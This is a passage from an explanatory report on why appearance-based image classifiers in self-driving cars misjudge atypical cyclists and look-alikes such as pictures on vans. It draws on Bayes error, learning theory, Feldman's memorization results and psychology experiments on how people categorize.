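# Visual features and conceptual knowledge in object recognition: where classification by appearance fails

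## What it means to recognize a cyclist by appearance

Object recognition is the task of identifying what kind of thing an image shows. An image classifier is a program that does this by taking in pixels and outputting the name of a class, such as Cyclist or Pedestrian. Most image classifiers work from appearance, learning from large collections of labelled pictures what the members of each class tend to look like. They do well on ordinary members but make more mistakes on members that look unusual and on things that look like members but are not. In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022), a paper on perception software for automated vehicles, Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki argued that no amount of image data can remove these errors, and used the cyclist as their example.

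In one such error, shown in a 2017 photograph, image-recognition software using an ordinary camera marked pictures of cyclists on the back of a van as real cyclists. Cognata, which builds simulators where carmakers test driving software, found the case, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors*. Cognata's chief executive, Danny Atsmon, concluded that every sensor has its own gap: pictures fool a camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) does not register glass, and radar detects mainly metal.

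A person looking at the same photograph has little doubt that the cyclists are a picture on the back of a van, because they know that the back of a van is a flat panel, that vans often carry pictures, and that real cyclists ride on the road, not on a door. None of this knowledge concerns what cyclists look like. The pictured cyclists look right, and the clues that they aren't real are in their surroundings or outside the image altogether. Training did not require the software to use those clues. Ben Nassi, a doctoral student at Ben-Gurion University and lead author of a study of such failures, says in EV Design & Manufacturing's *low tech chaos* that object detectors "are not trained to distinguish between real and fake objects". This is unsurprising, since every cyclist in a training set is itself a picture.

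### How a classifier arrives at a class

Training starts with images to which people have attached class names. A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers called weights, turns the pixels of each image into one score per class. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of class k is

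p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

A classifier with three classes, Cyclist, Pedestrian and Car, might give an image scores of 2.0, 1.7 and −0.4. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 5.47 and 0.67, which add up to 13.53, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. Salay and Czarnecki use the same three probabilities in their own example. The usual rule is to pick the class with the highest probability, which here is Cyclist by a small margin.

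During training the correct label is known, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that label. Here the penalty is 0.60 if the label is Cyclist, 0.92 if it is Pedestrian and 3.00 if it is Car. The training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this with more images, going through the whole collection many times. It doesn't specify which properties the network should use, so any pattern in the pixels that separates the images labelled Cyclist from the rest will lower the penalty, even if it has little to do with cycling. If most of the cyclists in the collection wear helmets, a helmet will raise the score for Cyclist.

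The softmax makes the probabilities add up to one over the classes on the list, so the classifier cannot output "none of these" unless its developers add that option. An object detector, the kind of program a car needs, classifies many regions of a single image and draws a box around each region it assigns to a class.

Developers decide which classes exist and which pictures illustrate them. Under a set of guidelines for self-driving systems reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, developers should give cyclists their own class, because they behave differently from pedestrians and scooter users. They should also label a diverse set of bicycle images, so that the system detects cyclists in many positions and from many viewpoints. Developers usually fix a classifier that misses objects by training it on more examples of them.

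### Visual and conceptual features

A visual feature is a property that a program can compute from the image, such as an outline, a texture or an arrangement of parts. A conceptual feature is a property that bears on what a thing is, whether or not it is visible in the image. An appearance-based classifier assigns a class using visual features it has learned from labelled images of that class and competing classes.

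Salay and Czarnecki define a cyclist by three conceptual features: something has wheels, a human rides it, and the rider's effort drives it. A photograph usually shows the wheels and the human, although a mannequin on a saddle would look much the same. Effort is harder to see. A still image can show a foot on a pedal but not whether the foot is pushing, and a rider on a small motorcycle may sit in nearly the same posture as a cyclist.

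Some features, such as having wheels, are both conceptual and visible, and a classifier can do well with properties like that. It has more difficulty when the property that determines the class is barely visible or not visible at all. *BIKED* (2021), a dataset of bicycle designs, contains a mild example. The main feature that identifies a track bike, the kind that people race in a velodrome, is its single-speed drivetrain, but the rear sprockets are a small detail in a picture of a whole bicycle. A network that worked from images had more difficulty with track bikes than two companion networks, one of which worked from design parameters. The dataset's parameters include the number of rear cogs explicitly. The image network was small by later standards, and the sprockets were hard to see rather than invisible, so a sharper image or a better network might well close the gap, though neither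 would help with a property that the image does not contain.

### Typical members and three accounts of concepts

There are three main accounts of what people do when they apply a word like "cyclist". The oldest, the classical theory, treats a concept as a definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains it, a concept consists of simpler concepts that state necessary and sufficient conditions (a bachelor is an unmarried man), and a person categorizes a thing by checking that it meets every condition. The three-part definition of a cyclist has this form. In prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, a concept is a summary of the features that members tend to have. The closer a thing comes to the summary, the better a member it is, and no single feature is required. In exemplar theory, a person compares the new thing with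 individual members stored in memory and picks the category whose examples it most resembles. The last two theories differ in how they handle unusual members. One remembered recumbent cycle can help a person recognize the next one, but it would barely change an average over all remembered bicycles.

Rosch based her case on the finding that people do not treat all members of a category alike. In a 1975 experiment, she had 200 American college students rate how good an example of furniture various items were. Chair and sofa ranked highest, lamp 31st and telephone 60th. Rosch and Mervis reported that people give such ratings reliably and that the ratings predict how they perform on other tasks. For example, people categorize typical items faster, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

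This gives a meaning to two terms. A typical instance is a member of a class that looks like most other members, and an atypical instance is a member that does not. A look-alike is something that resembles the members of a class without belonging to it, like the pictures on the van. (The psychologists' notion of typicality is wider, since it also takes in use and familiarity, but for an image classifier looks are what count.)

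People are often unsure whether a moderately typical item belongs to a category at all. *Natural categories* (1978) describes an experiment in which thirty students judged 540 pairs of an item and a category, in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. People who label training images are presumably inconsistent in the same ways, so some apparent classifier errors near a category boundary may reflect disagreement about the label.

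But an atypical member of a category can still clearly belong to it. People who find a robin a better example of a bird than an ostrich will still say that both are birds. Likewise, someone pedalling a recumbent looks unusual but is plainly a cyclist. Resemblance alone does not explain how people can be so sure of this, which is one reason to suspect that they also draw on something else. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dispute among psychologists gradually gave way to the view that prototypes, exemplars and theories (knowledge of what causes what) all play a part, even for the same subject matter. An appearance-based classifier has something like the first two, since it measures resemblance, in a complicated way, to the pictures in its training set.

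### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

A false positive is a non-member that the classifier accepts as a member, and a false negative is a member that it misses. On the road, one error can do more harm than the other. In a risk analysis of perception in automated vehicles, Lala considers a car that must distinguish a plastic bag from a human. If the software mistakes a bag for a human, the car brakes unnecessarily and the passengers get a rough ride. But if it mistakes a human for a bag, the car does not stop, and someone may die.

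Two ratios summarize the errors. Precision is the share of accepted items that really are members, and recall is the share of members that the classifier accepts. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 image regions, of which 100 contain a cyclist, and that the results (invented for the purpose) are these:

| | Cyclist | Not a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | 96 | 24 |
| Classifier rejects | 4 | 876 |

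The classifier accepted 120 regions, and 96 of them were cyclists, so precision is 96/120, or 0.80. It found 96 of the 100 cyclists, so recall is 0.96. If developers accept a region only when the probability of Cyclist exceeds 0.6, the image above that scored 0.55 is no longer accepted. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

A recall of 0.96 is good enough for most purposes, but it doesn't show which kinds of cyclist the classifier misses. Suppose the test set contains exactly four people on recumbents, and the classifier misses only those four. Recall is then 1 on typical cyclists and 0 on recumbent riders, but still 0.96 overall. The 24 false positives could likewise all be people walking bicycles. Because atypical instances are rare by definition, a classifier can fail on all of them and still score well, so an average over a whole test set is weak evidence about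 such errors.

A real figure from the time of the van photograph has the same limitation. Fairley (2017), in *The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem*, reported that Deep3DBox, then among the best systems, spotted 74 percent of the bikes in a benchmark test. This recall figure doesn't show whether the missed bikes were unusual or merely small, distant or half hidden. In the same article, the computer scientist Jana Košecká said that commercial systems were doing better as their developers gathered massive collections of road images. More data therefore does help with cyclists in general, and the dispute is over the errors that remain once there is plenty of it.

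### Six cases

Six examples recur in this report, four of them from Salay and Czarnecki. An example counts as a cyclist if it meets their definition, which requires wheels, a human rider, and propulsion by the rider's own effort.

| Case | Is it a cyclist? | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cyclist | Yes, a typical one | None in particular |
| A rider on a recumbent cycle | Yes, an atypical one | False negative |
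| A rider on a bicycle hung with flowers | Yes, an atypical one | False negative |
| A person walking a bicycle | No | False positive |
| A picture of a cyclist on a vehicle | No | False positive |
| The "BicycleRide" example | No, if it belongs to a class of its own | False positive |

The ordinary cyclist is there for comparison. Any classifier worth testing should get it right.

On a recumbent, the rider leans back in a low seat with the legs stretched out in front, so the outline is quite unlike that of a person upright on a saddle, but all three conceptual features are present. In the flower case, the bicycle has a normal shape, but flowers cover the frame and wheels and change the texture. A classifier that relies on outlines might recognize the cyclist on the flower-covered bicycle and miss the one on the recumbent, while one that relies on texture might do the reverse. Salay and Czarnecki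 call the flower case a false positive, but by their own definitions it is a false negative, since the person is a cyclist and the classifier misses them.

The person walking a bicycle is the hardest of the look-alikes to rule out visually, because the image contains a real human and a real bicycle, close together, and the human's effort moves the bicycle. The person is not riding it, but this shows only in how the parts are arranged (both feet on the ground, the body beside the frame), and even that may be hidden from some angles or by a parked car. Probabilities of 0.55 for Cyclist and 0.40 for Pedestrian would be unsurprising for such an image, and picking the higher one would produce a false positive.

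The cyclist pictured on the van, by contrast, has a perfect arrangement of parts, but there is no actual human or bicycle.

The last case comes from a figure of three images in the 2022 paper. The top image shows an atypical cyclist, as an example of a false negative, and the bottom right image shows a person walking a bicycle. According to the paper, a classifier would catch the bottom left image only "if there was a class BicycleRide". This seems to mean that the image shows something that looks like a cyclist but belongs to a class missing from the classifier's list. The softmax distributes all the probability among the listed classes, and Cyclist is the nearest. Adding BicycleRide to the list, along with enough labelled pictures of it, would fix this error but not errors on other look-alikes whose classes the developers had not thought of.

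## The argument that visual features cannot define a cyclist

In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki present a four-step argument that starts from what makes something a cyclist and ends with a limit on what training can achieve.

1. A thing is a cyclist because it meets the conditions in their definition (wheels, a human rider, the rider's effort), a list that they leave open with an "etc."
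2. These conditions do not fix a single look. Cyclists fall into subclasses, such as people on racing bicycles and people on recumbents, and their looks form clusters within the subclasses, not one cluster for the whole class.
3. A network trained only on images of objects learns the clusters.
4. Some cyclists lie outside every cluster, and some things that are not cyclists lie inside one. The network therefore "cannot ever achieve perfect accuracy", however many examples it gets.

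The argument depends mostly on its last step. If a network fails to recognize cyclists on recumbent bicycles, its developers can add pictures of them to the training data, and nothing in the definition of a cyclist prevents this from working. The word "ever" is justified only if some errors would remain whatever pictures the developers added.

### The paradox and the reply

Salay and Czarnecki also raise a paradox as an objection to their own argument. They propose a slower reasoning process that checks the classifier's output against knowledge about cyclists, but this process relies on the same camera. Before it can check that a thing has wheels, some component has to find wheels in the image. A wheel detector also classifies by appearance, so it can miss atypical wheels and accept look-alikes. It is hard to see why appearance should be enough to identify a wheel if it is not enough to identify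 a cyclist.

They reply that the reasoner can examine anything in view, not just the object's resemblance to a cyclist. Given a bicycle hung with flowers, it can check what covers the frame, identify the flowers, and use the knowledge that flowers may decorate a bicycle without turning it into something else. A classifier could do the same only if its training had covered flowers on bicycles and, by the same reasoning, everything else that can appear with a cyclist.

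This reply is better than it may seem because it doesn't require anyone to see flowers on bicycles in advance. A flower detector can learn from pictures of gardens and florists' shops, and the reasoner combines its output with the rest at the time of use. But if the flowers hide the wheels completely, the reasoner can't answer the question about wheels from the image. Salay and Czarnecki also concede that slow reasoning cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the input itself that no further training can reduce.

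The argument contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first, about meaning, is that appearance does not make something a cyclist. The second, about information, is that an image may not contain enough to settle whether it shows a cyclist. The third, about learning, is that the image does contain enough, but a classifier could use that information only with knowledge of everything that can appear with a cyclist.

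### What makes something a cyclist

The claim about meaning is the easiest to accept. If a mannequin replaces the rider, the photograph looks almost the same but no longer shows a cyclist. Someone riding a bicycle decorated with flowers is still a cyclist, even though the photograph looks different.

This argument implies very little about error rates, because appearance can be irrelevant to the definition of a class and still be an excellent guide to what belongs in it. A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, yet shopkeepers catch plenty of forgeries by looking at them. To draw a conclusion about errors, Salay and Czarnecki have to show that classifying by appearance sometimes fails, and this depends on images and training rather than on what "cyclist" means.

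Their three stated conditions also run into trouble. A person who pushes the rims of a wheelchair sits on a thing with wheels and drives it by their own effort. By the definition this person is a cyclist, though hardly anyone would say so. Other cases come out wrong as well, some of them in the opposite direction. (The last column is a guess at ordinary usage.)

| Case | Wheels | Human rider | Rider's effort drives it | Cyclist in ordinary usage? |
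|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing their own wheelchair | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person on a kick scooter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person coasting downhill on a bicycle | Yes | Yes | Not at the moment | Yes |
| Person on an electric bicycle, using only the motor | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |

Requiring pedals would exclude the wheelchair and the scooter, but also handcycles, whose riders turn a crank with their arms. Salay and Czarnecki presumably expected such problems, since their list ends in "etc." and they concede that classes like this one often have no conditions that every member must meet. Experiments can test whether people's own concepts have a defining core.

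The wheelchair case is a problem for the remedy, although it doesn't show that appearance defines a cyclist. A reasoner that checked only the three conditions would wrongly accept the wheelchair user. An appearance-based classifier would probably avoid this mistake, because a wheelchair doesn't look much like a bicycle. The developers of the reasoner would have to add conditions and exceptions as such cases turned up, much as the developers of a classifier keep adding pictures.

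The right answer may also depend on what the class is for. If the purpose is to predict how road users will move, an athlete in a racing wheelchair arguably belongs with the cyclists on an open road and with the pedestrians in a shopping street.

### Concepts for recognizing and concepts for classifying

Giunchiglia and Bagchi (2021), in *Classifying concepts via visual properties*, make this dependence on purpose part of a general account of concepts, based on the work of the philosopher Ruth Millikan. In their account, people recognize things with substance concepts and classify them with classification concepts. A substance concept is the ability to recognize that the thing in view is the same as one met before. It consists of visual characteristics collected over many encounters, such as how a fish looks from the front, from the side, or in dark water. With a classification concept, people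 sort things by properties they state in words.

Visual and conceptual categories do not match one to one. A person can recognize the same animal as a chinook salmon, a salmon, or just a fish. Whether a fish counts as a pet or as food depends more on what its owner plans to do with it than on how it looks.

In *Towards Visual Semantics*, Giunchiglia, Erculiani and Passerini (2021) give the example of someone who watches two shapes approach. The observer first sees two things, then two persons, and when they are close enough recognizes Karl by his white hair and Frank by his black hair and moustache. A dictionary would define a man as an adult male person, but the observer did not use this definition. In their other example, the definition of one kind of daisy states that the plant is native to Europe and the temperate regions of Asia. This is true, but it does not help someone identify a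 flower by looking at it.

Giunchiglia and colleagues agree with Salay and Czarnecki that verbal definitions do not reliably match visual properties, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion. Salay and Czarnecki want to apply the conditions for being a cyclist to the image, whereas Giunchiglia and colleagues think such definitions serve recognition badly. Their system groups objects into its own visual kinds, and a user then answers questions about how these kinds relate so that they come to match the user's words. A companion paper, *Object Recognition as Classification via Visual Properties* (Giunchiglia and Bagchi, 2021), criticizes ImageNet, a large image collection used to train many classifiers, for being built in the wrong order. ImageNet's makers took an existing hierarchy of word meanings and filled each entry with about 600 photographs on average, whether or not the members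 of the entry had anything visual in common.

The evidence for the alternative was limited in 2021. Giunchiglia and colleagues called their experiments preliminary, and their learning algorithm handled only two-level hierarchies. The picture of a cyclist on a van is also a problem for their approach. They want each visual kind to correspond to one concept in words, but a real cyclist and a pictured one may belong to the same visual kind when seen from directly behind the van. Further views, for instance from the side, would distinguish them. Giunchiglia and colleagues build their concepts from many such partial views, but a car may have only a few of them before it must either brake or continue.

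Two terms that Giunchiglia and Bagchi borrow from an older survey help separate these claims. The "sensory gap" is the difference between an object and what a recording of it contains, and the "semantic gap" is the difference between what one can extract from the recording and how a user interprets it. The wheelchair is an example of the semantic gap, while the picture on the van is an example of the sensory gap, since one camera frame may not contain the information needed to classify it.

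### What an image can settle

There is a standard measure of how far an input settles the class. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can reach on a given input. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the usual formula:

Bayes error = E[1 − max p(c | x)]

Here x is an input, such as an image, and p(c | x) is the probability that an input exactly like x belongs to class c. The best possible guess is the class with the highest probability, and this guess is wrong with probability 1 minus that maximum. E is the average over all inputs. If each input could belong to only one class, the maximum would always be 1 and the Bayes error would be zero.

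In an invented example, 10,000 crops (small rectangles cut out of road images) all look like cyclists. Of these, 9,950 show real cyclists and 50 show pictures of cyclists on vans and billboards. Nothing inside the crops distinguishes the pictures from the real cyclists, so each crop has a 0.995 probability of showing a real one, and the best rule is to accept them all. This rule makes 50 errors, which gives a Bayes error of 0.5 percent and a precision of 99.5 percent.

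Now suppose that the classifier also receives the scene around each crop, and that 45 of the 50 pictures are recognizable as pictures because the scene shows the edge of a van door or the frame of a billboard. The classifier can reject those 45 and still accept every real cyclist.

| Input | Accepted | Real cyclists among them | Precision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop only | 10,000 | 9,950 | 99.5% | 50 |
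| Crop and surroundings | 9,955 | 9,950 | 99.95% | 5 |

The larger input alone reduces the number of errors by a factor of ten, without any new training examples. Adding knowledge to the crop-only classifier would not have helped. The probability of 0.995 already reflects everything there is to know about crops of this kind, so a reasoner with a complete understanding of vans, bicycles and advertising would also make 50 errors if it saw only the crops. Slow reasoning, Salay and Czarnecki's remedy, can therefore beat a fast classifier only by using input that the classifier did not get, or by making better use of the same input when the classifier has an error rate above the Bayes error. The van picture, seen as a tight crop, needs more input, while better use of the same input might be enough for the flower-covered bicycle.

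Cropping an object out of a scene transforms the input, and *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing an input can never lower the Bayes error. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) gives the example of a function that drops the sign of a number. If one class consists of negative numbers and the other of positive ones, the function maps both classes onto the same values, and no later step can separate them. The 2019 paper also notes that the lost information may not affect classification. Cropping away the sky above an ordinary cyclist presumably loses nothing important, but cropping away the edges of a van door removes information that matters.

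It is a strong assumption that the crops are indistinguishable. Printed cyclists have flat shading, and a door may have a seam or a handle across the picture. A good network might detect clues that a person would overlook, in which case the true Bayes error is below 0.5 percent. For real images nobody knows p(c | x), so researchers estimate it, often from how much human labellers disagree. Using such estimates, Ishida and colleagues (2022) found in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that the Vision Transformer, then a fairly new type of network, had reached or nearly reached the Bayes error on CIFAR-10H, a set of very small pictures with labels from many people.

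But the labellers of CIFAR-10H saw only shrunken versions of the pictures. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) cautions that shrinking makes the labellers less certain and the estimate of the Bayes error unreasonably high. The estimate partly measures what the labellers could see, so it is not a limit on recognizing the objects themselves.

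The claim about information supports the word "ever". If even one type of crop could show either a real cyclist or a picture of one, no classifier that works from crops can be perfectly accurate, and more crops won't change this. But the result is quite modest, because the unavoidable errors might be one in two hundred, as in the invented example, or one in ten million. A wider view or another sensor may also remove many of them without anyone having to define a cyclist.

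### What a classifier would have to learn

For the claim about learning, suppose that the image determines the class, as it seems to for the flower-covered bicycle, which a person can recognize from one photograph. The Bayes error for such images is then zero or close to it.

The mathematics of neural networks supports the classifier here. Networks are universal approximators: a large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its input as closely as one likes. If the class depends on the image in some regular way, some set of weights will compute it almost perfectly. This does not show that training will find those weights, so theorems about learning are more relevant.

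Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a universal consistency theorem for classifiers that choose between two classes. (A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and most image networks use it or something similar.) The theorem covers a sequence of networks that grow with the training set. As the number of independent examples goes to infinity, their error converges to the Bayes error, the lowest any classifier can achieve, whatever the distribution of images and labels. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022) has a related result for infinitely wide and deep networks, which reach the Bayes error when trained with gradient descent, the usual procedure of small repeated adjustments to the weights.

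Taken literally, these theorems contradict the claim that a network must keep making errors on images that contain enough information to determine the class, no matter how many examples it gets. Its error rate on those images goes to zero as the number of examples grows without limit. Salay and Czarnecki's "ever" is therefore supported only by the claim about information. A network might still need far more examples than anyone can collect, which is a weaker claim about learning but perhaps a more important one in practice.

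The theorems don't rule this out, because they guarantee convergence for every distribution without giving a number of examples that would suffice for a given accuracy. Ko and Huo also derive rates of convergence, but only under further conditions on how the class depends on the input. The theorems also require that the inputs follow the same distribution in use as in training. A training set from this year won't contain a new type of cargo bicycle that comes onto the market next year.

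The number of examples needed could become unmanageable. As a rough count, suppose that 1,000 kinds of object can appear on or beside a cyclist, such as flowers, a child seat, a cello case or a dog. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and more than 166 million groups of three. Suppose also that developers collect a million images of cyclists, each with two of these objects, and that every pair is equally likely. The average pair then appears in about two images, and by chance about 67,000 pairs don't appear at all. Some pairs are actually much more common than others, so even more pairs would be missing.

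Each single object, however, appears in about 2,000 of the images. The collection is far too small if a network must be trained on a pair of objects before it can handle that pair. But if it can learn to disregard flowers and dogs separately, and then disregard both when they appear together, it has 1,000 things to learn and ample data on all of them. The count alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

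### Rare kinds of cyclist

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a more careful account of what happens when a kind does need examples of its own. He set out to explain why successful networks fit their training data almost perfectly, including the atypical examples. He treated each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few of them common and many rare. Pictures of birds, for example, divide into species, and further into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky.

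In a training set of n examples, many rare subpopulations will be represented by a single example, which Feldman calls a singleton. A singleton may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all images, in which case its label is worth learning because similar images will turn up in use. Or it may be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that it will practically never return. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases. It is safer to fit all singletons, including outliers, because memorizing an outlier does little harm, while ignoring a useful example reduces accuracy on its whole subpopulation.

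Feldman defines the memorization score of a training example as the probability that the trained model classifies it correctly, minus the probability that the model would do so if trained without that example. If a network recognizes a flower-covered bicycle only because that exact picture was in its training set, the score is near 1.

His main theorem puts a price on failing to fit. For singletons it states:

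expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

The lowest achievable error here is the lowest any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data, so it can be well above the Bayes error. The symbol α stands for the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. Multiplied by n, the expression α(1 − α)^(n−1) is the chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once.

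Feldman calculated this for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are singletons, and each one that the model fails to fit lowers accuracy by at least 0.47/n. With n = 50,000, getting all of the roughly 8,500 singletons wrong would lower accuracy by 8 percentage points. Feldman gives about 7 percent for a problem with ten classes, presumably because a model that guesses among ten classes gets some of them right.

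These figures are now in doubt because Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026), in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*, found a counterexample to the theorem. Feldman's coefficient depends only on how often the missed example appeared, but the counts of the other examples also carry information about that example's frequency. In the simplest counterexample, with three items and three draws, the coefficient is 0.3317, but the true value can be 0.3302.

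That difference is tiny, but in other cases the coefficient is far off. Suppose there are three items, each either common or extremely rare, and one of them appears once in 32 draws. From this alone, all three could still be equally common. But if one other item accounts for the remaining 31 draws, equal frequencies become extremely unlikely, and the item that appeared once is almost certainly very rare. In this case Feldman's coefficient is about 1,235 times the correct value.

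In their October 2026 paper, Assylbekov and Takhanov limit the scope of their refutation. Their extreme cases use frequencies that change with the sample size, the troublesome samples become rare, and the cost and the supposed penalty both shrink to zero. They also give a correct version, in which the cost of getting an observed example wrong is its expected frequency given the entire sample. This cost is never zero, so the basic idea survives. But they leave open whether Feldman's conclusions for Zipf's law hold, so 0.47/n and 7 percent are best taken as illustrations.

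The part of this theory that matters for cyclists holds whatever the exact coefficient. Suppose one cyclist in 100,000 rides a flower-covered bicycle. A training set with 100,000 cyclists has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them and the same chance of containing exactly one. A network that fits a single example has some basis for recognizing others, which it lacks if the set contains none. A training set ten times larger will almost certainly include a few, but it will have the same 37 percent chance of missing a kind of rider ten times rarer. This is perhaps the best argument for Salay and Czarnecki's pessimism about data. Each enlargement of the training set fixes errors on some rare kinds of cyclist and leaves errors on rarer ones, although the remaining errors affect fewer cyclists each time.

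More data also changes how a network handles the kinds it has already seen. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) explains that an algorithm with little data on a rare kind has to retain nearly every feature of its few examples. As examples accumulate, it can average out their accidental features and keep those that the kind has in common. A network trained on one picture of a flower-covered bicycle might learn about yellow roses and a brick wall. With a few hundred pictures, it would learn that a rider is always present, whatever the flowers.

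### Recombination and the whole scene

Feldman's whole account depends on the assumption that, for a significant share of the rare subpopulations, the algorithm cannot work out the label from the rest of the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists two further conditions: the rare subpopulations must make up a fair part of the data, for instance 5 to 10 percent, and the algorithm must be unable to tell genuine atypical examples from noise.

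The strongest objection to the claim about learning is that the first assumption may be false for cyclists. A network that has learned the outline of a rider from ordinary cyclists, and the appearance of flowers from balconies and gardens, may not need training images of flower-covered bicycles. Developers commonly train a network on a broad collection of images before they train it on road scenes, so it may already have been trained on thousands of images of flowers. Salay and Czarnecki say that the reasoner combines separate pieces of knowledge when they are needed, but it isn't obvious that a network cannot do some of this internally.

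*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of rare features. If so, a network that has memorized one recumbent and one flower-covered bicycle might be able to recognize a flower-covered recumbent. But the paper also describes generalization to unseen combinations as a significant, long-standing challenge, so developers can't assume that a network will manage it.

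Developers can also give the network the whole scene instead of a crop. This largely answers the claim about information, since it removed 45 of the 50 errors in the invented example, but it makes the learning problem larger. With ten accompanying objects in view instead of two, 1,000 kinds of object form about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. Nearly all of this variation is irrelevant to whether the cyclist is real, and a network could learn to ignore it without losing accuracy. But a network trained on too few scenes may learn coincidences, such as that cyclists tend to appear near trees.

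*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this trade-off for a simplified classification problem. Processing that shrinks the input while keeping the two classes as far apart as before can lower the error of a classifier trained on limited data, even though no processing can lower the Bayes error. A classifier that works from crops might therefore outperform one that works from full scenes until the training set is large enough, and then fall behind it on pictures of cyclists. Developers can only find out how large that set would have to be by testing.

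## Experiments on people: when appearance and category come apart

Salay and Czarnecki assume that people, unlike appearance-based classifiers, have a concept of a cyclist that doesn't depend on how cyclists look. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions since the 1980s, using animals and household objects. In a typical experiment, they describe something that looks like one kind of thing but has the origin, insides or purpose of another, and ask people what it is. People who classify by concepts should ignore the misleading appearance.

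### An object between a coin and a pizza

In one of the best-known of these experiments, published in 1989, Lance Rips asked people to imagine an object halfway in size between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they had ever seen. According to Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, people generally thought the object was about equally similar to both, but more likely to be a pizza. This is a problem for prototype theory, which implies that an object equally similar to two categories should be equally likely to belong to either.

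People presumably chose the pizza because they know that quarters come in one size and pizzas in many. They may know this from facts about how coins and pizzas are made, but they could also have learned it by looking. Suppose, for illustration, that quarters average 25 millimetres across with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that pizzas average 250 millimetres with a standard deviation of 50. An object 75 millimetres across is then 100 standard deviations from the average quarter but only 3.5 from the average pizza, so it is far more likely to be a pizza. A network could learn this difference in variation from labelled pictures that show how big things are. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating resemblance as only distance from an average, but not against classifying by appearance.

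In 1993, Rips and Collins found something similar with temperatures. They told people how the daily maximum temperatures of two places were distributed, then gave them a particular temperature. When people judged how typical it was of each place, they tended to go by its distance from the middle of the distribution. When they judged which place it came from, they relied more on which source was more probable. A softmax classifier also estimates which class is more probable, without needing concepts.

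### Animals that change their looks

Frank Keil asked children about a horse with painted stripes that made it look like a zebra. Older children said it was still a horse, but younger children did not. According to Hampton, Keil called the younger children's starting point "original sim", meaning that children's first concepts rest purely on similarity, which deeper knowledge later replaces. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked children whether an animal would still be the same kind without its blood and bones, or without its fur and skin. The children's answers depended more on the insides.

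Painting a horse doesn't change its insides, so Rips used a more drastic alteration. In his story, toxic waste turns a bird-like creature into something that looks and acts like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like offspring. People rated the altered creature on a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect). The average was about 7.1 when they judged which kind it was more typical of, but 4.5 when they judged which kind it was more likely to be. In a companion story, a bird-like creature grows naturally into an insect-like adult. People rated the young creature as more typical of a bird (3.2) but slightly more likely to be an insect (5.8).

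These results seem to show that people distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. But both membership averages are close to 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, which could mean either that everyone was unsure or that people firmly disagreed with each other.

In 2007 Hampton and two colleagues repeated the experiment to find out which. They wrote 16 stories about animals that changed. In one, an animal that "looked and acted just like a hummingbird" came to look and act like a bee, but its offspring were like hummingbirds. An accident caused the change in half of the stories, and natural growth caused it in the other half. In the first experiment, 32 Princeton students gave average ratings for accidents that were fairly close to Rips's, at 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership. But the students did disagree with each other, as 12 consistently said that an accident had changed the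 animal's kind and the other 20 said that it hadn't.

Hampton's team suspected that asking each person about both typicality and membership encouraged them to give different answers. They therefore asked each student in a new Princeton group only one of the two questions, and the gap between typicality and membership disappeared. In a third experiment, 93 students at the University of Georgia chose a kind for each animal both before and after the change. This made them more willing to say that the kind had changed, although the team had expected it to make them reluctant.

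| What the students did | Number of students | Said that the animal changed kind | Said that an accident did not change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated typicality and membership | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Rated membership only | 32 | 19 | 8 |
| Chose a kind before and after | 46 | 37 | 6 |
| Chose a kind before and after, with no mention of offspring | 47 | 46 | 1 |

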